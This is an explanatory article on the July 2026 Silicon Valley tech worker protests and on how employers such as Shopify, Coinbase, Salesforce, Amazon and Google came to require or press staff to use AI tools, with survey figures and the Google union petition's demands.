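# Pressure to use AI tools at work as a grievance in the 2026 Silicon Valley tech worker protests

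## What happened in July 2026, and where did AI tools come into it?

In July 2026, technology workers in the San Francisco Bay Area told the Los Angeles Times that they were under growing pressure to use artificial intelligence (AI) tools at work while layoffs spread through their industry. Most of these tools are assistants built on large language models, which write and check code, draft documents and answer questions. Two protests took place in the area that month. On July 11, a crowd marched through San Francisco to the offices of the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. On July 16, Google employees rallied at the company's headquarters in Mountain View and delivered a petition about job security.

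The two protests had different aims. The marchers wanted AI companies to commit to a conditional pause in building more powerful systems, while the Google employees wanted better protection against layoffs. Neither group formally demanded that employers stop pushing staff to use AI. Some Google workers do complain bluntly about that pressure, but it came up indirectly at the July rally, through concerns about workload and losing their jobs.

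### Mandates and layoffs

An AI adoption mandate is an employer's instruction or expectation that staff use AI tools at work, whether or not the employer states a penalty for those who don't. This includes a manager's repeated hints, which can put as much pressure on an employee as a written rule. By 2026 such expectations were common in the Bay Area. KQED's *AI Is Changing Tech Work* reports that tech firms expect most of their employees to use AI regularly, in sales as well as in engineering. Some employers attach consequences to these expectations. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta, for example, grades employees on their AI use in performance reviews.

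Mandates to use AI tools are easy to confuse with other grievances, such as surveillance and layoffs that management attributes to AI. Meta also records its employees' keystrokes and mouse movements to train AI models, which would be surveillance even if nobody there had to use an AI tool. Bansal (2026), in *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push*, mentions compulsory use, surveillance and AI-related firings in a single sentence. The workers she interviewed often had more than one of these in mind, so it is hard to say how much of their anger is about the mandates alone.

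Bansal counted close to 400,000 tech workers who had lost their jobs since 2025, more than 150,000 of them in the first half of 2026. Fortune reported that in a single week that spring, Meta announced it would lay off 8,000 people and Microsoft offered buyouts to roughly 8,750 of its American staff. Some employers named AI as a reason. TechSpot noted that the business software company Oracle cut 21,000 jobs over a year and acknowledged that adopting AI had led to some of the cuts. At the payments company Block, chief executive Jack Dorsey cited efficiency gains from AI when he eliminated more than 4,000 roles, almost half the workforce. Google has not confirmed that AI was behind its own cuts, but its engineers could see other companies saying that AI had made staff unnecessary, while their own managers were telling them to use more of it.

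### The march of July 11

The San Francisco march was called "Stop the AI Race". Protesters met on a Saturday outside OpenAI's headquarters in Mission Bay, then walked to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Google's AI research division. Banners read "AI is not inevitable" and "Pause AI".

Estimates of the turnout are loose. The local news site Mission Local reported "hundreds" of protesters in *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco* (Hunter, 2026). The writer Robin Sloan, who took part, put the crowd in the "low hundreds" in a blog post the next day, *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026). The two estimates are compatible, but Sloan's is more useful because it rules out a crowd near a thousand.

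The organisers' only demand was that the chief executive of every major AI laboratory publicly commit to pausing the development of frontier models, the most capable AI systems, if every other major laboratory in the world credibly did the same. This condition won over Sloan, who would not have joined a march against AI in general but admired a protest with an achievable objective. Sloan pointed out that Anthropic's own research institute had said something similar, that the company would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too.

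This demand offers very little to an engineer whose manager wants more AI use, because a pause in frontier development would leave every existing tool in place. Sloan argues in passing that the models already available would keep businesses and researchers busy for decades, and that the march was not a call to outlaw them. An employer could honour the pause in full and still require its staff to use existing coding assistants. Sloan does list AI's profound effects on the economy among the reasons for caution, so worries about work had some place in the march. But the marchers addressed the AI companies as developers of a technology, while Google's employees addressed Google as their employer five days later.

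### Why engineers had seldom unionised

The Google rally was the more unusual of the two events because of who took part. For most of the industry's history, software engineers had little reason to join a union. Employers competed for them and paid them well, and an engineer who disliked a job could usually find another, often faster than they could improve the old one by organising. Fortune's account of the tensions behind an earlier Google walkout described a workforce known for its high pay and perks, in a place that had "long worshipped at the altar of meritocracy". People who believe that talent sets their pay tend to negotiate it individually. A Meta employee in London who is now trying to organise colleagues told Bansal that their old attitude was "high pay, chance of layoff, fair deal, I'll take it". Emily Mazo, who researches tech workers' collective action at Columbia University,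 told Bansal that just under 6% of the industry's workers are union members. The first recognised majority union of software engineers in the United States, at HCL Technologies in Pittsburgh, dates only from 2019.

Tech workers had protested before, mostly about other things. Mazo describes a wave of protests from roughly 2014 to 2019 over issues beyond their own working conditions, such as immigration policy and government contracts. Companies ignored many of those protesters or retaliated against them, and from 2019 to 2022 workers turned to their own conditions, writing open letters, starting pay transparency projects and forming some unions. The Alphabet Workers Union (AWU), a union of workers at Google and its parent company Alphabet, dates from 2021 and is part of the Communications Workers of America.

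Since then, it has become harder to leave for another job. Layoffs.fyi, a website that logs job cuts as companies announce them, has counted over 800,000 people in the industry who have lost their jobs since 2022, according to a Washington Post report excerpted in Slashdot's *As AI Transforms Silicon Valley, Some Tech Workers Face Evaporating Financial Security*. In the same report, the labour sociologist Ruth Milkman observed that tech workers were getting a taste of the unsteady jobs and lost autonomy that other workers have long complained about. "Low-wage workers are used to it," she said. Mazo thinks AI has made the insecurity worse because AI companies' promises of productivity gains and automated programming have given employers a kind of permission to cut staff. The promises can have this effect even if they aren't true.

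### The rally of July 16

About 20 workers began delivering the petition at 9 a.m., according to Quartz. They went to the offices of Thomas Kurian, who runs Google's cloud business, and senior vice presidents Rick Osterloh and Nick Fox. None of the three was there, so the workers slid copies under the doors. At the office of Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, a member of his team promised to pass the petition on.

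Accounts of this reception differ in tone. In KALW's *Google workers are demanding job security protections* (2026), Kaylee Lubick, a senior software engineer who had flown across the country to take part, recalled dark suites and a locked door, although the workers had emailed ahead. In KQED's *4,500 Google Employees Demand Job Security Amid Big Tech Layoffs* (2026), union leaders described the conversation with Pichai's staff member as productive. Google told KALW only that it was aware of the activity and respected people's right to voice opinions and gather safely.

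The crowd outside was small. KQED reported dozens of workers, The Next Web's *Google workers rally at Mountain View HQ* reported roughly 100, and Quartz and ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026) both reported more than 100. The petition, with more than 4,500 signatures, is better evidence of support. Quartz puts the union's membership at about 1,400 and Alphabet's global workforce at nearly 191,000, so the signatories outnumber union members by more than three to one but make up a little over 2% of all staff. That percentage somewhat understates support, since the petition is for workers in the United States and Canada and the headcount is global.

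According to the timeline on the Alphabet Workers Union's *Googlers for Job Security* campaign page, the campaign began inside Google in January 2025 with just over 400 signatures and had passed 2,000 by that April. Signing then slowed, and the union had published 2,319 signatures by early October 2025. Nearly half of the July 2026 total therefore came in the last nine months or so, though the comparison is rough because the union may not publish every name. Layoffs elsewhere probably helped, and The Next Web reported that Meta's cuts had galvanised the campaign. Those cuts came during Google's annual product event in May, where, according to CWA, union members with clipboards canvassed employees in the queues. The signature counts don't distinguish people who signed because of AI from those who signed because of layoffs in general.

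### The petition's demands

The full letter to Pichai, published in the Alphabet Workers Union's *Googlers for Job Security* petition, contains four requests:

- **Guaranteed severance.** Every laid-off worker would receive at least the package that Google offered in January 2023, when it cut about 12,000 jobs. The union contends that packages have shrunk since.
- **Voluntary exits before compulsory layoffs.** Google would have to run a voluntary exit programme, an offer of severance pay to employees who choose to leave, before it dismissed anyone against their will. The payment could not fall below the guaranteed minimum.
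- **No rating quotas.** A rating quota is a rule that a set share of employees must receive low performance ratings, whatever the group's overall standard. Managers could no longer give or change a rating to fit such a distribution.
- **Severance as leave.** Workers could take their severance as extended paid leave instead of a lump sum. They would stay on the payroll for longer, which matters most to employees on work visas, who have only a short time to find a new sponsor after a job ends.

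KQED reported that the workers' third demand was to end Google's whole review system, Googler Reviews and Development (GRAD), but in the letter they object only to quotas within it. Google denies forcing any distribution of ratings, TechSpot reported.

None of the letter's four requests would change what Google expects of its staff in using AI, so managers could have kept pressing engineers to use AI tools even if Pichai had granted them all on July 16. The word "AI" does not appear in the letter. Its complaints are about repeated layoffs at a company in a strong financial position and about ratings that fail to reflect individual merit.

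The petition's age partly explains the omission. The union held its first forums to settle the demands in August 2024 and later added only one, severance as leave, in autumn 2025. The text was thus drawn up in response to the layoffs of 2023 and 2024, well before workers voiced their complaints in 2026. Tech workers can target a specific AI practice when they want to, as they did at Meta, where more than 1,600 employees had by June signed a petition against the company's programme for recording their computer use.

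### How the grievance entered all the same

Speakers on July 16 also talked mostly about layoffs. One described a colleague who brought a four-year-old to "take your child to work day" and learned there that the job was gone. Another described employees who lost their visa sponsorship along with their work. Parul Koul, a software engineer and the union's president, contrasted the cuts with Google's growth, saying its valuation had risen from over $1 trillion to over $4 trillion in the same period. In the press reports of the day, AI appears mainly in background written by the journalists, so anyone citing the rally as a protest against AI mandates is relying more on that background than on the speeches.

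The clearest testimony on AI pressure came a month earlier, when Dan Freedman, a union member who had been a software engineer at Google for 14 years, spoke to Bansal. He said the company had once welcomed employees' suggestions and questions, but now had an AI mandate that had raised the pressure immensely. He felt caught in a "vice from both sides" because he had to do more work and had to "use this thing that doesn't work to do that work". Engineers at Google used to take pride in careful, deliberate work, but leadership's guidance, as Freedman put it, had become "ship it now".

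Freedman is one engineer, and an active union member with a case to make. Other evidence can test his claim that the tools don't work, and he may be wrong about much of the work Google does. His account is still valuable because it connects the AI mandate to workload and job insecurity. The mandate comes to him as a demand for speed, so he experiences it as extra work. He also told Bansal that he was anxious about losing a job that no longer felt meaningful, at a time when engineers could not count on finding another. "Everything feels so much more fragile," he said. His point is that engineers no longer have the other job offers that would let them ignore a tool they dislike, or leave.

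Performance ratings are the most likely link between this complaint and the petition. Nobel Barakat, another Google engineer, told Business Insider (in remarks repeated by Quartz) that colleagues were working longer and longer days in the hope of avoiding a sudden poor rating. Barakat did not mention AI. But if an employee's use of AI tools can affect a rating, and a poor rating makes a layoff more likely, then employees who are reluctant to use the tools put their jobs at risk, even if nobody has threatened them. Ending rating quotas would reduce that risk, because managers would no longer have to give someone a poor rating, but it would leave the mandate in place.

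Koul's words fit this reading but don't prove it. She asked for conditions in which employees could bring new ideas to life "instead of working in an environment driven by fear". Ezra Wu, a union member who was gathering signatures at the May event, said, "We need security to be creative". The Next Web concluded that the union's pitch was less about resisting AI outright than about who absorbs its costs. The demands support that conclusion, since three of the four concern the terms on which people leave.

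Freedman told Bansal that the union first wanted a solid understanding with Google about how the company would handle people's jobs. "Then we can start making more powerful demands," he said. He did not say whether those demands would include a limit on AI mandates.

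## How did using AI at work become a requirement?

When Freedman described an AI mandate at Google in June 2026, such mandates were little more than a year old. Until early 2025, tech employers mostly bought AI tools and encouraged staff to try them. Over the next year, several told staff that using AI was part of the job and began asking about it in performance reviews. Some also wanted proof that AI could not do the work before they would hire another person, and one chief executive said he had fired engineers who missed a deadline to sign up for the tools.

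Companies did not take these steps in a fixed order. Shopify took three of them in a single memo in March 2025, and Coinbase had dismissed engineers before Google first counted AI use in its engineers' reviews. The form of the requirement also varied. A chief executive's memo leaves little doubt that AI use is required, while employees at Salesforce and Amazon have had to infer from dashboards and managers' questions how much their AI use matters.

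### From encouragement to expectation

Workday, a business software company in the San Francisco Bay Area, was still relying on persuasion in June 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported that 79% of its employees had embraced AI. Fortune called this a tough sell, because employers had to encourage workers to do more with AI while reassuring them that they wouldn't lose their jobs to it. One Workday executive said AI had made developers at least 20% more productive and acknowledged the fear that companies would need fewer people. "That could be true," the executive said, but Workday preferred to deliver more product with the same number.

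Many workers were not persuaded to use AI tools, so companies were paying for a good deal of software that their staff did not use. Barth (2026), in *Google, Meta, Amazon*, cited a survey of more than 3,200 business and IT leaders by the consultancy Deloitte. It found that workers' access to AI tools had grown by 50% in a year, but fewer than 60% of those with access used them in their daily work.

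In the summer of 2024, Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the Canadian e-commerce company Shopify, urged his staff to tinker with AI. He later decided that this had been "too much of a suggestion". In a memo dated March 20, 2025, according to BetaKit's *Shopify CEO Tobi Lütke tells employees to prove AI can't do the job*, he told them, "Using AI effectively is now a fundamental expectation of everyone at Shopify." He added that they were welcome to try opting out, but he could not see that working. He posted the memo on X in April because he believed that someone was leaking it.

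The text that Shopify employees received is the clearest written mandate of the period, though it is less strict than its reputation suggests. Lütke set no minimum amount of use and didn't require a particular product. Developers could choose among several coding assistants and direct their own learning. He did require teams to explore with AI when they built prototypes, and the rules applied to executives, including himself.

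### AI use in performance reviews

Lütke also announced that Shopify would add questions about AI use to its performance and peer reviews. He said that many people give up after one disappointing answer from an AI model, and that feedback from colleagues would help them persist. He may well have meant this as coaching, but an employee who reads it in the same memo as "stagnation is slow-motion failure" has good reason to think the answers will affect their rating.

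Microsoft took a similar step in June 2025. Julia Liuson, president of its developer division, wrote to managers that using AI was "no longer optional" and was "core to every role and every level". She told them to include AI use in their "holistic reflections on an individual's performance and impact", according to HR Grapevine (2025), which drew on a Business Insider report. A manager could therefore mark someone down for avoiding AI, but had no threshold to apply. Davis (2025) reported in *'No Longer Optional'* that Microsoft was still considering a formal measure. The article's headline described Microsoft staff as "mandated" to use AI, which fits Liuson's wording but slightly overstates the evidence, since she led only one division and was writing to managers.

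By early 2026 this had spread to some of the Bay Area's largest employers. Barth, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, named Google and Meta among the companies that had put AI use into their reviews. At Block, Dorsey ordered every employee to use generative AI daily and made this part of performance evaluations, according to the newsletter AI Central (2026). A commentator's account is weaker evidence than a published memo, but the rule it describes is stricter than Lütke's because it sets a frequency. In November the Washington Post, excerpted in Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026), reported that some workplaces required employees to use a specific number of tokens, the small units of text AI companies use to measure and bill usage, or to log a certain amount of time on AI platforms.

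### AI before a new hire

Lütke's memo also required teams to "demonstrate why they cannot get what they want done using AI" before asking for more staff or resources. He suggested that they imagine what their area would look like if autonomous AI agents, programs that carry out a series of tasks with little supervision, were already part of the team. Managers with too much work had previously needed to show that the work existed, and now they also had to show that software could not do it. If the request failed, the existing staff presumably had to absorb the work, with or without AI.

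Salesforce, the business software company that was long San Francisco's largest private employer, published no similar rule, but chief executive Marc Benioff said it had hired no new engineers in its 2026 fiscal year because coding agents had given it "extra capacity", People Matters reported. He has also said that the models can't yet operate autonomously and that Salesforce still needs its engineers.

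Barth reported that some companies refuse to hire candidates who can't demonstrate fluency with AI. This makes leaving less helpful for a Bay Area engineer who dislikes one company's mandate, because the next employer may want proof of the same skill.

### Coinbase and the engineers who were fired

The most quoted case is the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said on a podcast in August 2025 that he had bought licences for two coding assistants, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, to cover every engineer. Colleagues warned him that adoption could take months. "I mandated it," he said, as Fortune (2025) reported. He posted a message in the company's Slack chat telling all engineers to get set up by the end of the week.

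*Coinbase's CEO Fired Software Engineers Who Didn't Adopt AI Tools* (Shibu, 2025) reports that engineers who missed the deadline had to explain themselves to Armstrong on a Saturday. Some had a good reason, such as having just returned from a trip. "Some of them didn't, and they got fired," Armstrong said. Fortune (2026) quoted the remark again when Coinbase announced layoffs the following May.

Armstrong wanted engineers to onboard, meaning to set up the tools and learn the basics, and promised training before anything more. His Slack message told them, "You don't have to use it every day yet". An engineer could have met the deadline and then hardly used Cursor for weeks. Retellings often describe engineers who refused to work with AI, as Storyboard18 did even though it quoted the message. The case is good evidence that an executive would fire people over AI adoption, but not that Coinbase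 fired anyone for using AI too little.

The distinction may have been little comfort to the employees who remained. Shibu reported that Coinbase was already writing 33% of its new code with AI and aimed to reach 50% by the end of that September. The target applied to the company as a whole, but it implied that engineers would be expected to do more than sign up.

### Salesforce: a requirement to train and an expectation to use

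It can be hard to tell whether a company requires employees to use AI or they only have that impression, as the case of Salesforce shows. In June 2026, 404 Media's *Salesforce's Internal AI Leaderboard Has Teams Competing for Little Trophies* described internal dashboards that tracked which AI tools each team used and who had earned badges for AI training. A current employee, speaking anonymously, said executives were "pushing everyone hard" and that staff generally had to use AI every day and use all the tools available for their role. The employee also said colleagues knew that their use of AI "already is or will soon be" linked to their ratings.

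The employee's phrase "already is or will soon be" suggests that they had not seen a rule, and they complained that the company had not been open about what it expected. Salesforce's spokesperson told 404 Media that the boards had nothing to do with performance. In July the company told Semjonova (2026), in *Salesforce Is Tracking How Employees Use AI*, that it had no companywide leaderboards for AI usage and used dashboards to understand adoption and find obstacles. It added that usage would naturally vary between teams.

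In 2025, Salesforce told all employees to become "Agentblazers", its name for people who complete its courses on AI agents. 404 Media reported that they had until the summer of 2026 to earn the badges. When 404 Media saw the figures, only around 30% had the lowest badge for the year. That share would probably be much higher if the company had been punishing people for missing badges.

Semjonova's anonymous source also alleged that senior people tracked each employee's token consumption and that the figures fed into profiles showing the employee's performance. The source conceded that nobody had explicitly threatened to lay off light users. Salesforce has written that it added token-based metrics to its standard engineering performance dashboards, though the dashboards it described compared teams and parts of the business. The company's denials cover the badges and the leaderboards, but they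 do not quite rule out managers considering someone's AI use when deciding on a rating, as employees suspect they do.

Semjonova also heard that some employees were afraid to admit they needed help with AI and didn't know where to begin. Salesforce replied that it offers training and workshops and that 91% of its staff feel confident using AI in their daily work. But employees who are afraid to admit they are struggling are unlikely to say so in a survey run by an employer that tracks AI adoption.

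### Amazon: the same pressure outside the Bay Area

Seattle-based Amazon is a useful comparison because its employees have described the pressure in more detail than most. In 2026 more than half a dozen of them, from software engineers to user experience researchers, spoke to the Guardian. According to People Matters' summary of their accounts, managers routinely asked whether staff could complete an assignment with AI, even where the technology might not suit it. One employee estimated that the tools worked properly in about one attempt in three. Denny, a software engineer in the retail division, said the pressure had led to "worse quality code" and more work. Gizmodo's *Amazon Employees Say AI Is Just Increasing Workload* drew on the same interviews, so it is not independent evidence.

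Landymore reports in *Amazon Programmers Say What Happened After Turn to AI Was Dark* that engineers also told the New York Times, in separate interviews, that Amazon was making them use AI while giving them more work and tighter deadlines. Some compared their jobs to the drudgery of the company's warehouses. All of this testimony comes from people willing to complain to a reporter, a tiny fraction of Amazon's corporate workforce, so it can't show how widespread the experience is. It does show that engineers on different teams saw the push for AI as a demand for more output, much as Freedman did at Google.

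Some Amazon employees have described a target for 80% of developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, with the company watching adoption closely. The target doesn't require every developer to use AI, but a manager whose team is below 80% has an obvious reason to press those who don't. Amazon also wanted staff to use its own agent platform, MeshClaw, and CXM's *The AI Backlash Arrives* (2026) reported that some employees automated unnecessary tasks to inflate their figures.

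The pressure came as Amazon cut about 30,000 corporate jobs in roughly four months, including 16,000 in one round in early 2026. Chief executive Andy Jassy had warned employees in June 2025 that Amazon would need fewer people for some existing jobs. Denny told the Guardian that anyone who didn't turn fully to AI would "risk becoming obsolete and being let go in the next layoff". That is one engineer's reading, and Amazon is not known to have such a rule, but employees who had watched two large rounds of cuts could draw the same conclusion without one.

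Amazon's leaders give a different account. Jassy promised in July 2025 that AI would "make all our teammates' jobs more enjoyable" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Andy Jassy says Amazon has chosen to 'embrace' AI*). The company has also kept hiring junior staff. In Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns*, Matt Garman, head of the cloud business Amazon Web Services, discussed Amazon's plan to bring in 11,000 interns and junior employees. This suggests that Amazon does not expect AI to replace beginners, though the hiring does little to help the experienced staff it laid off.

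By December 2025, more than 1,000 Amazon employees had signed an open letter against the company's approach to AI. The letter covered much more than compulsory use of AI tools. Signatories warned of "staggering damage to democracy, our jobs, and the earth" (Paoli, 2025, *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter*). The number of signatories therefore doesn't show how many employees object to mandates, and the same is true of the number of people at the July protests in the Bay Area.

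### Why employers insisted

The best argument for a mandate is that people learn to use AI by using it. Lütke argued that using AI well takes a lot of practice, and that the tools are too unlike older software for existing habits to carry over. Someone who writes one vague prompt and gets a poor answer will conclude that the tool is useless. On this view, a requirement keeps reluctant staff practicing through the unrewarding early weeks. Salesforce likewise reported that buying tools and telling developers to use them had not been enough, and that it needed new ways to measure and support adoption.

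There is some evidence that requiring people to use AI gets them to start. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied a large medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to send at least 200 queries a month to an internal AI assistant. First-time use rose significantly after the mandate, but employees also sent many queries just to meet the target, which the company later halved. Lütke's requirement sets no number, which avoids that problem but gives employees no way of knowing when they have done enough.

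Executives also promise higher productivity. Benioff put the gain among Salesforce's engineers at around 30%, according to Business Chief's *Salesforce Plans to Spend US$300m on Anthropic AI Tokens*, and Lütke wrote of already outstanding colleagues using AI to get "100X the work done". Benioff was estimating the gain at his own company, and Lütke was expressing enthusiasm rather than reporting a measurement. Some critics of mandates partly agree with the executives. Arvind Karunakaran, a management researcher at Stanford, co-wrote a report which found that compulsory AI use may raise productivity in the short term, the Washington Post reported. He objects to the later effects, when employees feel devalued and start using the tools mindlessly just to meet the requirement.

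If the gains are real, competition makes them hard to forgo. Lütke compared Shopify to the Red Queen's race in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, where one has to keep running to stay in place. He argued that in a company growing by 20% to 40% a year, every employee must improve at least as fast just to "re-qualify" for their job. This is a serious commercial argument, but it would startle someone already worried about a layoff, because by this standard an employee whose work stays as good as before is falling behind.

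Companies that sell AI tools have another reason to want their own staff to use them. The Daily Herald's *Automation comes for tech jobs in the world capital of AI* noted in September 2025 that Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce all sell such tools while rolling out similar ones internally. Employees can find faults before customers do, and it is embarrassing for a seller if its own engineers prefer a rival's product. *Microsoft to evaluate employees for using internal AI* reported that Liuson's instructions aimed to increase the use of services such as GitHub Copilot, which Microsoft owns. Salesforce's internal guidance, which Semjonova saw, encouraged staff to favour the company's own products over outside ones, though a Salesforce spokesperson said staff could use whatever tools were most relevant to their work.

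This motive can conflict with the claim that staff benefit from the tools. 404 Media saw figures showing that use of Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building AI agents, had fallen by more than 60% in various teams, while ChatGPT remained popular with many. Those employees still used AI but had stopped using the product their employer sells. Ordering them to return to Agentforce would raise its usage figures but hide their preference for another tool, which the company needed to know about.

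The least flattering explanation, which comes from outsiders, is that employers have spent heavily on AI and need people to use it. *Use AI on the Job—Or Else*, published by the recruitment and consulting firm Korn Ferry, quotes a commentator named Ackermann, who attributed the trend to "a massive push to prove that AI investments made sense". Amazon planned about $200 billion of capital spending in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure, Platformer reported, and Salesforce planned to spend $300 million on tokens from Anthropic. The explanation fits spending on workplace tools better than spending on data centres. A company that has bought a coding licence for every engineer looks wasteful if half of them go unused, but Amazon's data centres mainly serve paying customers, and its own developers' use of AI would not make the centres profitable.

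### How common are these requirements?

Outside the technology industry, employers rarely require workers to use AI. In Omni Calculator's *1 in 4 Workers Secretly Avoid AI at Work (2026 Survey)* (2026), a June 2026 survey of 918 employed American adults, 4% described their workplace's general stance on using AI as "Required: I am told I must use it". The sample came from Prolific, an online research platform, and was balanced to match the US census. Founder Reports' *AI in the Workplace Statistics for 2026* (2026) put the share whose employer requires AI use at 6%. Its April survey, also conducted through Prolific, covered 2,078 employed Americans, according to Founder Reports' *AI in the Workplace Report* (2026). SurveyMonkey (2026), polling for CNBC in the third quarter, also found 6%, and another 55% of workers said their company had no official AI policy.

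Surveys that ask about expectations or pressure produce much higher figures. SHRM, the American association for human resources professionals, surveyed 5,875 workers in March and April 2026 and found that 45% of those early in their careers felt pressure to use AI. Workers said the pressure came from their leadership (38%) and direct managers (36%) about as often as from themselves (37%). Employers' answers are even higher. CXM's *Majority of U.S. Companies Now Require AI Use, Survey Finds* reported a poll of 1,295 business leaders by the website AIResumeBuilder, in which 58% said their company required AI.

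| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni Calculator | 918 US workers | "I am told I must use it" | 4% |
| Founder Reports | 2,078 US workers | Employer requires AI use | 6% |
| SurveyMonkey | Workers | Company requires AI | 6% |
| SHRM | 5,875 US workers | Employer uses negative consequences to encourage adoption | 15% |
| Omni Calculator | 918 US workers | Employer provides official tools it expects them to use | 22% |
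| Omni Calculator | 918 US workers | Leadership "pushes it, but it is not a rule" | 26% |
| SHRM | Early-career workers | Feel pressure to use AI | 45% |
| CXM | 1,295 US business leaders | Company requires AI in some or all roles | 58% |

The three Omni Calculator rows matter most because the same people gave all of those answers. Only 4% said their employer told them they must use AI, but more than five times as many had tools their employer expected them to use. When asked how they felt about being expected to use AI, just 38% chose the reply "I am not expected to use AI at work". Most of the rest accepted that they faced some expectation, though hardly any of them would call it a rule. A reporter could therefore cite this survey to claim either that AI mandates are rare or that most workers are expected to use AI.

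The gap between workers' and business leaders' figures exists partly because the surveys counted different things. AIResumeBuilder counted companies, and 34 points of its 58% came from companies that required AI only in specific positions. Leaders may also encounter more pressure to use AI than their staff do. In Omni Calculator's sample, 36% of senior leaders had tools they were expected to use, against 19% of employees without management duties. Even so, 58% is hard to reconcile with actual use. *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp, 2026) reports that in February 2026 half of employed Americans used AI in their role at least a few times a year and only 13% used it daily, based on a Gallup survey of 23,717 employees. The workers' figure of around 5% is the better estimate of formal requirements across the country.

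Omni Calculator's 4% figure is a poor estimate for Silicon Valley because only 14% of its respondents worked in technology and software, while most worked in other fields such as health care, retail and education. The national results also suggest little anger. When expected to use AI, 4% of the same sample felt resentful and 6% anxious, while 19% were indifferent and 12% relieved. The Bay Area workers who complained in 2026 had employers who pushed AI much harder than most, in an industry that was cutting jobs, so their reaction may be quite different from that of office workers elsewhere who face less pressure.

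## What did Google expect of its employees?

In July 2025, a senior director at Google said that the company had no mandates on using AI. By February 2026, a spokesperson had confirmed that managers could consider AI use when they evaluated employees. Google is not known to have issued a companywide memo like Lütke's between those dates. Employees learned of its expectations through speeches, emails, job descriptions and individual managers, so the demands varied considerably between teams.

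### From "no mandates" to performance reviews

In June 2025, Megan Kacholia, a Google vice president of engineering, emailed software engineers to ask them to use AI to improve their coding, according to *Google Reportedly Told Its Staff to Use AI More* (Shibu, 2025). *Google's 2025 Performance Review* (Red Hot Cyber, 2025) reports that she also mentioned changes to some engineers' job descriptions. *Google increases pressure on employees to adopt AI* (People Matters), citing Business Insider, reports that Google formally added AI use to the requirements for certain software engineers.

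The denial of any mandate came a few weeks after that email. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Ryan Salva, a senior director of product, said Google simply expected people to get the job done in the most efficient way, including by using AI. That expectation is still a mandate in the broad sense.

According to Shibu's summary, Pichai told employees at an all-hands meeting that July that they had to use AI daily for Google to move forward. The remarks quoted in *'We have to accomplish more...'* (Kumar, 2025) are less direct. Pichai said that companies usually add a lot of staff in a period of extraordinary investment, but that Google now had to "accomplish more by taking advantage of this transition to drive higher productivity". Brian Saluzzo, who leads teams responsible for Google's core technical infrastructure, wanted AI used in more coding work so that engineers would move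 faster. Neither man threatened anyone in these remarks, but Pichai was asking for more output without the usual increase in staff.

That August, several employees told Business Insider that managers were asking them to demonstrate how they used AI. The employees expected these demonstrations to count in performance reviews. A Google spokesperson said the company encouraged AI use but did not consider it in reviews. One sales employee said reviews still depended mainly on sales numbers, but that Google rewarded people who used AI to build workflows that colleagues could reuse. Google's *Five strategies for deeper AI adoption at work* similarly suggests that employees document what works and turn it into templates for others.

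Google's position had changed by February 2026. Four employees told Business Insider that managers now expected some non-technical staff to use AI in their daily work, People Matters reported. Two non-technical workers said their AI use would count in GRAD, the company's rating system. One employee said Google expected deeper AI skills from senior staff than from junior staff. Some sales employees said they had informal weekly quotas for using tools that record customer calls and take notes.

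Google's spokesperson confirmed that managers in technical and non-technical jobs had discretion to evaluate employees on their use of AI. This contradicts the denial of the previous August, so the policy probably changed in the six months between. The spokesperson did not confirm the weekly quotas, which only employees have reported. Because each manager could decide, Google had no common standard for how much AI use was enough.

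The strictest known instruction came from Google co-founder Sergey Brin in April 2026. In an internal memo, he required every engineer working on Gemini, Google's main AI model, to use the company's own AI agents for complex, multi-step tasks. The Decoder's *Google builds elite team to close the coding gap with Anthropic* describes the memo, relying on The Information. It adds that Google ranked teams by their use of a coding tool called Jetski and that some teams outside DeepMind had to attend AI training. Brin's order covered only Gemini engineers, not the whole company.

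Google was also changing how it hired. Exponent's *Google's AI-Assisted Coding Interview (2026 Guide)* (2026) describes a pilot on some American teams in which candidates for junior and mid-level engineering jobs use Gemini during a coding interview, so Google can see how they work with AI before hiring them. Salva had said the previous July that candidates already had access to AI tools, so the new part may be the formal format.

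The share of Google's code written with AI rose quickly. Pichai put it at 25% of new code in October 2024 and "well over 30%" in April 2025. Chief financial officer Anat Ashkenazi said it was around 50% on the earnings call for the last quarter of 2025, and Pichai said 75% in April 2026. Google may not have counted the same way each time. An engineer who still writes everything by hand will stand out when three-quarters of new code comes from AI, though a companywide share is not an instruction to any one engineer.

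### How a rating is decided

Google introduced GRAD in May 2022 to replace twice-yearly reviews, which only 53% of staff had considered "time well spent" in an internal survey, Fortune (2022) reported. Under GRAD, employees have check-ins with their managers during the year and receive one annual rating. The five ratings, from highest to lowest, are Transformative Impact, Outstanding Impact, Significant Impact, Moderate Impact and Not Enough Impact. The top rating is for someone who has "achieved the near-impossible", according to Recruiting News Network.

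When GRAD began, Google told staff that it expected 6% of full-time employees to be in a low rating category that put them at higher risk of corrective action, up from 2% under the old system. It expected 22% to receive one of the two highest ratings, down from 27%. That left 72% in between, almost the same as before, so the change mostly moved people from the top of the scale towards the bottom.

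Williams (2022) reported in *Google is toughening its performance reviews to identify 10,000 low performers* that Google asked managers in November 2022 to identify about 10,000 low performers, or 6% of staff. Whether that figure is a quota depends on what happens when a manager disagrees with it. In a department of 100 people, Google would expect six low ratings. The 6% is a forecast if the department head can report only two and explain why, but a quota if they have to find four more.

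The Alphabet Workers Union states on its campaign page that Google managers can give each GRAD rating only to a set percentage of workers, and that such quotas are illegal in some other countries where Google operates. In its petition, the union complains more cautiously that GRAD "encourages a particular distribution". KQED reported that Meghan Day, a senior software engineer who spoke at the July rally, described the distribution as a bell curve.

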